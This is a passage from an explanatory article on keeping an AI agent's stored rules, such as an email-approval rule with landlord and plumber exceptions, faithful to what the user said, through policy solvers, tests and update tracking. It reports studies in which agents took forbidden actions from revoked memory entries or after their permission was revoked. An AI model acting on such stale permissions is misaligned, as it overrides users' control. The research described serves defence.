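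When a rule is stored as a record or policy code, somebody has to correct the faulty field, because putting the user's words back in the context window doesn't change the rule that the gate enforces. In the system that Habib and colleagues built, each flag comes with the source sentence and a one-line reason from the judge. A person accepts the rule or corrects its record, and software then rebuilds the policy in seconds without a model. The reasons often showed what needed changing. When the judge caught a resource that was too broad, it named both the wrong resource and the right one 81% of the time.

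For the email rule, a useful message would be "The stored rule has no exception for repair emails to our landlord. Restore it?" The user can answer that without rereading the whole policy. Until they do, the gate can keep holding unapproved outside emails, including repair emails to the landlord.

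## How can two versions of a rule be compared case by case?

Two wordings of a rule are equivalent if they give the same result in every case. A developer can therefore compare a stored rule with the original by listing the cases where their results differ, regardless of how similar the wording is. If the list is empty, the rule hasn't changed. Otherwise, each entry describes a kind of email that the user can recognise, such as a message to the landlord about the rent.

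Four yes-or-no facts settle every case under the email rule:

- *E*: the email has a recipient outside the company.
- *A*: the user has approved the draft.
- *L*: the landlord is the only outside recipient.
- *R*: the email is about repairs.

The set of landlord repair emails, written *L* in the earlier formulas, now corresponds to the cases where the facts *L* and *R* both hold. The original rule forbids sending when *E* holds, *A* does not, and *L* and *R* do not both hold. With ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

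forbidden = *E* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *R*)

### Comparing three summaries

A model might shorten the rule to "No outside email without approval, except to the landlord", "No outside email without approval", or "Never email outside the company". The four facts have 16 combinations. In eight of them, no recipient is outside the company, so every version permits the email. The table shows the other eight, with each changed decision in bold.

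| True besides *E* | Example | Original | "…except to the landlord" | "No outside email without approval" | "Never email outside the company" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A quote to a client | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| *R* | A leaking tap, to a plumber | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid | Forbid |
| *L* | A later rent date, to the landlord | Forbid | **Permit** | Forbid | Forbid |
| *L*, *R* | A dripping tap, to the landlord | Permit | Permit | **Forbid** | **Forbid** |
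| *A* | An approved quote to a client | Permit | Permit | Permit | **Forbid** |
| *A*, *R* | An approved request to a plumber | Permit | Permit | Permit | **Forbid** |
| *A*, *L* | An approved email about the rent | Permit | Permit | Permit | **Forbid** |
| *A*, *L*, *R* | An approved repair request to the landlord | Permit | Permit | Permit | **Forbid** |

The summary that exempts the landlord differs from the original in one case. It is looser, because it lets the agent ask for a later rent date without showing the user the draft. "No outside email without approval" also differs in one case, but it is tighter, because the agent has to ask before reporting the dripping tap. "Never email outside the company" is tighter in five cases, because it blocks the report about the tap and all four kinds of approved draft.

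Algebra gives the same answer without a table. A stored rule is looser wherever the original forbids an email and the stored version doesn't. The summary that exempts the landlord forbids *E* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*L*, so its looser cases are:

*E* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬(*L* ∧ *R*) ∧ ¬(*E* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*L*) = *E* ∧ ¬*A* ∧ *L* ∧ ¬*R*

The right-hand side describes an unapproved email to the landlord about something other than repairs. Swapping the two rules would reveal any cases where the rule became stricter, but there are none here.

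The number of differing cases is a poor measure of harm. The single looser case covers every future email to the landlord about the lease, the deposit or the rent. The number also depends on which facts the developer lists. Adding a fact that neither version mentions, such as whether the email has an attachment, would double the number of differing cases.

### How solvers compare policies

Each new fact doubles the number of combinations, so 50 facts have more than a quadrillion. Software can still compare policies with that many facts because it doesn't have to examine the combinations one by one.

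*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presents Margrave, a tool that converts each policy into a decision diagram, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in a decision such as permit or deny. The diagram merges identical branches and skips questions that make no difference. Margrave then combines the diagrams for two versions into one, whose endpoints are pairs of decisions such as "deny before, permit now". For the access policy of a real conference-management system, with 50 yes-or-no variables, Margrave took about two seconds to load the policy and two milliseconds to compare two versions.

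Fisler and colleagues call this kind of comparison change-impact analysis, and it works even if nobody has written down what the policy should achieve. In one example, a university adds teaching assistants to its grading policy and carelessly gives them the same rights as faculty. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new version permits but the old one did not. Four involve final grades, which the change should not have affected, so an attentive administrator could spot the mistake from the list alone.

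Margrave also found a fault in the grading policy that shows why the definition of *L* needs the word "only". The policy let students receive grades, and a request could contain several actions, so a student could assign a grade in the same request as receiving one. Similarly, if *L* meant merely that the landlord was among the recipients, an email about the dripping tap could also go to a stranger.

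Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, uses a tool called Zelkova to compare its customers' access policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues describe it in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*. Zelkova translates each policy into a logical formula and passes the formulas to SMT solvers, programs that either find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist. To test whether policy *X* is no more permissive than policy *Y*, the solver looks for a request that *X* allows and *Y* doesn't. Testing both directions shows whether *X* is equivalent to *Y*, less permissive (tightened), more permissive (loosened) or incomparable, meaning that each policy allows some request the other doesn't.

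One of their examples shows how an exception can make a loose policy look strict. Policy *X* lets students read an exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and its answers. Policy *Y* lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova proves that *Y* allows everything *X* allows. *Y* also lets a stranger read the answers, because its exception names only students.

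In another example, a policy for a message queue accepts a message if its source, when it has one, is a particular approved source. A message without a source also meets this condition, so anyone can send one, and Zelkova marks the policy as open to the world. The email rule would have the same flaw if somebody stored the approval exception as "every approval on record comes from the user", because a draft with no approvals on record would pass.

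AWS has also released an open-source policy language called Cedar and tools to compare policies written in it. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* works through a photo-sharing policy that lets users see their own photos and other people's public images. A developer splits it into three rules: owners may see their photos, anyone may see image files, and nobody may see private files. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because the ban on private files now stops owners from seeing their own private photos. When the developer replaces the ban with an "unless" clause on the rule for image files, the tool reports that the versions are equivalent. Splitting the email rule can separate an exception from its ban in a similar way.

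A mistake in such a tool could make two different policies appear equivalent. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) therefore gives computer-checked proofs for five Cedar analyses, including equivalence. The proofs guarantee that if the equivalence analysis finds no difference, none exists for any well-formed request, and that if it finds one, it constructs a request that shows the difference. Both guarantees assume that the underlying solver is correct. According to Torlak, Zelkova has only the first guarantee, so it can raise false alarms.

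These comparisons are fast enough to run after every rewrite. Zelkova answered 99% of a million questions within 160 milliseconds each. In a demonstration on eight sample applications, Torlak's analyses typically solved a query in less than 40 milliseconds and found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

Developers have started to use the same methods for AI agents. According to Yu and colleagues, Mondl and colleagues translate agents' instructions into Cedar and use its analyser to find rules that conflict or have no effect. Yu and colleagues also report that the third version of Progent, which allows or blocks an agent's tool calls, uses a solver to classify each policy update as narrowing or expanding what the agent may do.

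### Conditions that solvers cannot handle

Margrave supports only part of the policy language it was built for, leaving out complex conditions, values of different types and resources arranged in a hierarchy. Zelkova handles text patterns, numbers and internet addresses, but returns "unknown" if a policy contains something it doesn't support or the solver runs out of time. Software that compares versions of an agent's rules should treat "unknown" as a failed check and keep enforcing the original version.

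A solver also can't look up facts about the world. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* warns that its comparison uses only the information in the policies, so it can't check whether an account belongs to a particular organisation. A solver could prove that two versions of the email rule treat the landlord's stored address the same way, even if that address belonged to somebody else.

The solver can prove that both versions use the yes-or-no value of the fact *R* in the same way, but it can't determine from an email whether *R* is true.

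A solver treats differently worded terms as unrelated facts, which causes problems when a summary changes a term. Suppose the stored rule exempts emails to the landlord about "maintenance" and the other version says "repairs". The solver will report two differences: an email about repairs but not maintenance, and one about maintenance but not repairs. The developer could define the two terms as equivalent, but then the solver would no longer report a difference for an email about the annual boiler service, which is maintenance but perhaps not a repair.

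### Test cases for rules that stay in prose

A solver can't check a summary until somebody translates it into a formula. The software can instead show a model a sample email and one version of the rule, ask whether the agent may send the email, then repeat the question with the other version and compare the answers. Sample emails can't cover every case, so they need to be near the rule's boundaries, where a small change in the facts changes the answer.

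One way to choose them is to remove each part of the rule in turn and write an email that exposes the loss.

| Words that a summary might lose | Email that exposes the loss | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "outside the company" | An unapproved agenda for a colleague | Send |
| "unless I've approved the draft" | An approved quote for a client | Send |
| "to our landlord" | An unapproved repair request to a plumber | Ask |
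| "about repairs" | An unapproved email to the landlord about the rent | Ask |
| The whole landlord sentence | An unapproved report of a dripping tap to the landlord | Send |

These five emails would reveal any one of these losses, as long as the model applies each version correctly. They would also reveal the loss of the whole rule, because the agent would then send the two emails it should ask about. For a numerical limit, such as a ban on purchases above $100, the boundary cases would be purchases of $100 and $100.01.

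In *Automated test generation for access control policies via change-impact analysis*, Martin and Xie automate test writing for formal policies. They note that writing tests by hand is tedious and often leaves some of a policy's behaviour untested.

Each test also needs a right answer from a source other than the stored rule. Comparing two versions reduces this work, because the user or developer only has to judge the emails on which the versions disagree. However, a disagreement may come from the model's inconsistency, so the software should repeat the question before reporting a disagreement. And if the model wrongly answers that both versions allow the email about the rent, the comparison will show no disagreement.

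In Datla and colleagues' system, a language model writes tests for each rule based on its recorded scope, conditions and exceptions. The tests include harmless prompts that should pass and adversarial ones meant to provoke a violation. The model does this only for rules that can be tested from an AI system's inputs and outputs. Only 50 of the 427 rules qualified, and none of the 51 from the EU AI Act did. The system can also slightly reword a source clause and check whether the extracted rule responds as it should, which can expose an unreliable extraction.

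Tests that a model derives from a record, such as those in Prose2Policy, can't reveal an exception that the record has already lost. In the guard programs by Zwerdling and colleagues, a model writes examples of compliance and violation, and the system regenerates the code until it passes. Yu and colleagues make the related criticism that this provides assurance only for those examples. Zwerdling and colleagues also scored the result on 61 separate hand-written tests, which are a more independent check.

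Recorded sessions can provide test cases, so a model doesn't have to invent them. When Yu and colleagues replayed NOMOS's rules over successful sessions, they flagged any rule that would have refused at least 90% of an agent's calls to a particular tool. This caught the reversed rule about overdue bills but none of the airline rules, although one wrongly refused cabin changes. A rule that has lost an exception may still be right in most recorded cases and so stay below the 90% threshold. For one combination of rule and tool, the successful sessions contained no calls to test. A rarely used exception could go untested in the same way, for example if nobody reported a repair during the recorded weeks.

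### When the formal original is wrong

A solver compares formulas, so somebody has to translate the user's sentences into formulas before the solver can check a stored rule against them. If the translation is wrong, the solver will compare the stored rule with something the user never said.

Suppose the translator drops "about repairs" from the original. If the summary also omits it, the solver will correctly prove that the two formulas are equivalent, and the agent will be free to negotiate the rent.

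The result is worse if the summary has kept "about repairs". The solver will find that the summary forbids the email about the rent while the mistranslated original permits it, so the software will report the accurate summary as tightened. If the software then "restores" the original from the formula, it will loosen a correct rule.

Keeping the user's exact words beside the formula prevents a mistranslation from replacing them, but somebody still has to notice the mistake. A developer could have two different models translate the user's words into formulas, then use a solver to list the cases where the formulas give different results. This would catch an exception that only one model dropped.

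### Showing the user the cases that differ

The user knows what the rule was supposed to mean, but few users can check a formula. *Margrave Query Based Policy Analysis*, a set of slides about the Margrave tool, recommends that tools "prefer examples to proofs" so that people can use them without training in logic. In Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, a query about two conference policies returns such an example. The policies differ on whether a reviewer may read an assigned paper despite a conflict of interest. A person can judge that case without reading either policy.

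For the email rule, the software could ask, "The rule I've stored would let me send this message to your landlord without checking with you: 'Could we pay this month's rent on the 5th?' Is that what you meant?" The user answers based on what they intended, so the answer can reveal an error that the formula and the summary share.

A few well-chosen examples can rule out several misreadings. The table compares the original rule with three versions that differ in what they exempt from approval.

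| Unapproved email | Original | Exempts the landlord | Exempts repairs | Exempts nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A later rent date, to the landlord | Ask | Send | Ask | Ask |
| A leaking tap, to a plumber | Ask | Ask | Send | Ask |
| A dripping tap, to the landlord | Send | Send | Send | Ask |

Each version gives a different set of answers to the three questions, so the user's answers identify the right one. The software needs all three answers to tell the original from every other version. But if the user wants to approve even the report about the dripping tap, only the version that exempts nothing fits, so the software doesn't need the other two answers.

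When there are many differing cases, the software should group them before asking. The five cases under "Never email outside the company" fall into two groups: approved drafts, and repair emails to the landlord that the user hasn't approved. *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* describes a related method that AWS uses to condense a complex policy into a short list of statements about who has access.

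The question has to make clear that it is about the rule. A user who reads the email about the rent and replies "yes, fine" may only be approving that email. If the software treats the reply as a decision about the rule, every later email to the landlord will go out unchecked. It would be safer to follow a "yes" by asking about the general consequence, "So I can email your landlord about anything without asking?"

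When a rule contains a vague term such as "repair", the user's answer about a clear example also won't settle the unclear ones. A dripping tap clearly counts as a repair, so asking about it won't show whether mould or a missing smoke alarm does. The software can leave those cases until the agent has a real email about one of them to send.

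## What happens when the user changes a rule or adds an exception?

Suppose that on Wednesday 14 October the user writes, "The plumber is fine too, but only this week." The correct stored rule now permits more than the user's first two sentences did. A check that compares the rule only with those sentences would report that it had been loosened and might undo the change, so the software has to check the rule against later messages too.

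The system may also fail to update the stored rule, or may keep the change after the week ends. *MemFail* (2026), a benchmark for agents' memory systems, describes similar failures in which a system drops details when it summarises or keeps an old fact when a contradictory one arrives.

### The plumber exception in each kind of storage

A pinned list gains a third exact quotation. The model has to connect "too" with the landlord exception and decide whether the plumber exception also covers only repairs. If the agent rereads "this week" in November, the phrase will seem to refer to a week in November, so the software should pin each message's date along with its words.

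A condition-action record needs a third exception with the plumber's address, the subject and an end date. To set the end date, somebody has to decide whether "this week" ends on Friday or Sunday.

Policy code needs a new version. If the user confirms that the exception covers only repairs and ends on Sunday, the gate gains these lines:

```
    if outside contains only the plumber's address
       and the email is about repairs
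       and today is no later than Sunday 18 October:
        ALLOW
```

Let *W* be the repair emails to the plumber that the agent sends by the end of Sunday. The rule now permits *A* ∪ *L* ∪ *W*, where *A* and *L* are still the approved drafts and the landlord repair emails. From Monday, no new email can belong to *W*, so the original limits apply again even if nobody deletes the exception.

The new version also needs new tests.

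| Unapproved email | This week | Next week |
|---|---|---|
| A leaking tap, to the plumber | Send | Ask |
| A leaking tap, to a different plumber | Ask | Ask |
| A dripping tap, to the landlord | Send | Send |
| A quote, to a client | Ask | Ask |

The landlord email would show whether the end date had been attached to the wrong exception. If a solver compares the old and new versions of the rule, they should differ only in how they treat repair emails sent to the plumber this week without approval.

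### What the software has to know about a change

| Information | For the plumber message | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who said it | The user | Another person's remark may change the rule |
| When | Wednesday 14 October | The software can't tell which week the user meant |
| Which rule it amends | The ban on unapproved outside emails | The exception may become a separate rule with no effect on the ban |
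| How long it lasts | Until the end of Sunday 18 October | The exception may become permanent |
| What it replaces | Nothing | The software may delete the landlord exception |

*Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a user who authorises an agent should know how long its access lasts, which actions it may take and which need separate confirmation. Permission for one task should not give the agent general permission to act in the user's account. A system that stores rules also needs a reliable way to distinguish a change made by a rule's owner from text that only claims to be one. For example, *Mandato* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, requires a digital signature for a revocation.

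The case in the last row of the table is easy to get wrong. "The plumber is fine too" adds an exception, while "Use the plumber instead" might replace the landlord exception. "Ask me about everything from now on" would end both exceptions. When a user moves house, the new address replaces the old one, but a new exception has to stay in force alongside the ban it partly contradicts. Software that kept only the latest statement could store "the plumber is fine" and lose the ban.

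### Keeping the source of each permission

A record of what the agent may do needs to include the grounds for each permission, because a later change may remove one ground and leave another. Suppose the user lets the agent email anyone the landlord names for repairs, and the landlord names the plumber. The user then separately allows emails to the plumber for this week. If the user later withdraws permission for the landlord's contacts, the agent may still email the plumber until Sunday. A record that contains only "plumber: allowed" can't show this, because it doesn't list the two grounds separately.

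Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *ResidualAuth* that this problem grows quickly when people or agents can pass permissions to one another. Two histories can produce the same permissions now but require opposite decisions after the same revocation. With *N* people or agents below the owner, a complete map of who can currently pass permission to whom, directly or through others, can leave at least *N*(*N* − 1)/2 yes-or-no facts unsettled, which is 45 facts when *N* is 10.

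Choi and colleagues also tested whether models could keep track of such changes. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, read eight batches of events and updated their own notes, which could hold 1,024 tokens, after each batch. The models then received another revocation and had to decide whether an action was still allowed. The researchers arranged the histories in pairs with opposite answers and counted a pair only if the model got both right, so a model that always refused would score zero.

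| What the model received | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | 57 of 96 pairs | 61 of 96 pairs |
| The full history | 90 of 96 pairs | 86 of 96 pairs |
| An exact record of the permissions | 94 of 96 pairs | 88 of 96 pairs |

The exact records fitted within the same 1,024 tokens, so lack of space doesn't explain the poor results with the models' own notes.

Good notes did not guarantee a correct answer either. In the tests with expiry dates, a program using Gemma's notes passed a set of checks in 30 of 32 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those 30 correctly. For the plumber exception, having software compare the date is safer than asking a model whether the week is over.

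### A registry that only adds rules

*Lost in Context Compaction* defines a constraint as staying in effect until the user revises or revokes it, or its scope ends. The paper's extractor keeps a registry of rules. It uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to find instructions meant to last in each user message. The model also receives the agent's previous message so that it can interpret phrases such as "do that going forward". For each new constraint, it writes a one-sentence version and saves a short supporting quotation.

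The registry kept 90% to 95% of the constraints in the tests, depending on the type of conversation, far more than ordinary compaction did. But the constraints never changed during the tests, so these figures measure how well the extractor identifies rules, not how well it handles changes to them.

The paper's appendix describes how the extractor adds constraints but gives no step for revising, revoking or dating them. The model uses the existing registry only to avoid duplicates. If the user writes on Thursday, "Actually, check with me before emailing the plumber," the extractor may add another line to the registry and leave the earlier permission in place. The agent would then have to work out which line is current. If the extractor misclassified the new message as a repeat of the original ban, it might add nothing.

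The extractor might also leave out the original plumber message. Its instructions are to keep only what would clearly still apply after an unrelated question several turns later, and to discard uncertain cases. Losing a temporary ban would do more harm. If the user wrote, "Don't email our landlord this week, we're arguing about the deposit," and the extractor discarded it, the agent could email him a repair request that week.

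A developer could keep every message in a history but give the model only the rules now in force. *Mandato* similarly adds corrections to its log as new entries and never alters old ones. A record like this lets the software show why the agent was allowed to email the plumber last Thursday, even though it isn't allowed to today.

### Old exceptions that stay in force

Many memory systems mark an outdated entry as invalid instead of deleting it. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested whether that mark stops an agent from using the entry. They loaded five memory systems with an old policy and its replacement, then asked an ordinary question about the subject. In one scenario, the old policy allowed agents to send personal data to outside vendors and the new one banned it.

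When the systems received the change as plain text, they often failed to record that the old policy had ended. Zep recorded this in six of nine scenarios, Graphiti in four, and mem0, langmem and cognee in none. But Zep didn't pass this information to the application, so developers couldn't use it to filter out old policies.

In another test, the researchers themselves marked the old policy as superseded. Graphiti still returned the old policy by default, and mem0 did so when they switched off its usual filter. Both ranked the old policy above the new one in every scenario. Across nine models, agents took the forbidden action in 43% of 1,620 trials. A filter that removed marked entries before the agent saw them reduced this to zero. Telling the model to ignore superseded policies reduced it only to 37%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was out of date.

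In five scenarios, the agent's instructions also forbade the dangerous action. Agents took it anyway in 4.6% of trials across four of those scenarios, but in 46.1% of trials in the fifth, which concerned deleting backups. Only the backup prohibition had an exception, which allowed deletions that the chief information security officer had approved in writing. But the old policy in that scenario was also the only one worded as taking priority, so Shen and colleagues can't tell which feature caused the high rate.

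They also built a guard that looks for two entries with incompatible values for the same subject and withholds the older one. When dates were missing, an early version inferred the entries' age from the order of search results. In one system it withheld the current policy and kept the old one, which raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%. If the revised guard can't determine which entry is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict.

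This method can still mishandle some exceptions when the dates are accurate. The ban on outside emails and the later permission for the plumber could look incompatible, and if the guard withheld the older entry, the ban would disappear. The permission therefore has to be linked to the ban as an exception, so that the software doesn't treat it as a replacement.

An exception can also end between drafting and sending. In *τ*-bench customer-service tasks, *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) revoked an agent's permission just before its first change. When nothing checked permission again, agents running on Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet models each made unauthorised changes in all three attempts. They made none when the software checked permission as the action ran, or when they had already seen a notice of the revocation. Likewise, if the agent drafts an email to the plumber on Sunday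 night and sends it on Monday, the software needs to check permission as the email is sent. That check also needs current information, and *Mandato* blocks actions if its list of revocations is older than a set limit.

Some exceptions end after a set number of uses instead of on a date. If the user allows one email to the plumber and two agents are working on the leak, each may see that the permission is unused and send an email. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a remedy for purchases that would also work here. Before an agent acts, the software checks that the permission is available and reserves it for that agent in one indivisible step, so the other agent can't use it.

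### Changes that never reach the stored rule

Most tests of memory updates concern facts about a user, not instructions. *Supersede* (Patel, 2026) used 78 questions about facts that had changed during real conversations, such as where somebody lived. GPT-5.4 answered 92% correctly when it could see the relevant conversations, but only 77% when it had to rewrite a 300-character note after each session and answer from the note alone. When asked where Rachel had moved, it replied that it had no information about her, because the update was missing from the note.

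In a smaller test with GPT-4.1-mini and 25 questions, accuracy fell from 68% to 28% when the history grew from about two sessions to 48. Raising the note's length limit about 24-fold left accuracy at 28%, since the extra space helped on four questions and hurt on four others.

Clear wording helps while the model can still see the history. When Patel gave leading models artificial histories with explicit updates, they answered every question correctly. A user might therefore write, "Until Sunday 18 October, you can also email our plumber about repairs without asking. Everything else stays the same." The wording won't help if the software later drops the sentence. Patel also reports that in OpenAI's own evaluation, its memory feature succeeded at updating outdated context 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024. According to Google's documentation, Gemini profile updates can take days, so much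 of a one-week exception could pass before the update takes effect.

*From Tools to Teammates* (2025) tests this more directly, using instructions that change over several coding sessions. The more often an instruction had changed, the worse models followed it on average. A landlord exception that the user has revised four times may therefore be harder to follow than one that has never changed. This is a reason to give the model one current version.

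Users don't always say that a rule has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 cases in which a later message implies that an earlier fact no longer holds. In one, a user who cycled to work later mentions a broken leg. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right response 55.2% of the time. When both messages concerned the same subject, the model recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but in only 30% if the question assumed that the old fact was still true.

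If the user mentions moving to a new flat, "our landlord" probably refers to somebody else. The stored exception still has the old landlord's address, so the gate would let the agent report the new flat's dripping tap to the wrong person. A request to "tell our landlord about the tap" might not prompt the agent to check the address.

Chao and colleagues found that a memory system can retrieve an outdated entry without correcting it. When a new message arrived, LightMem found the old entry in 60.5% of cases but flagged only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update. As soon as new information arrives, their prototype, CUPMEM, looks for entries that the change might affect and marks each one to keep, retire, replace or treat as unknown. With GPT-4o-mini, it raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did less well on ordinary requests that didn't mention the change, with 32% to 43% correct.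 For the moved tenant, "unknown" would be the right mark for the landlord's address, and the gate should ask before using it.

The software can also show the user each change as it stores it: "Until the end of Sunday 18 October, I can email your plumber about repairs without asking. The landlord exception stays the same. Is that right?" The user can then correct the date or the scope before the agent sends anything. If no message appears, the user knows that the software may not have stored the change.
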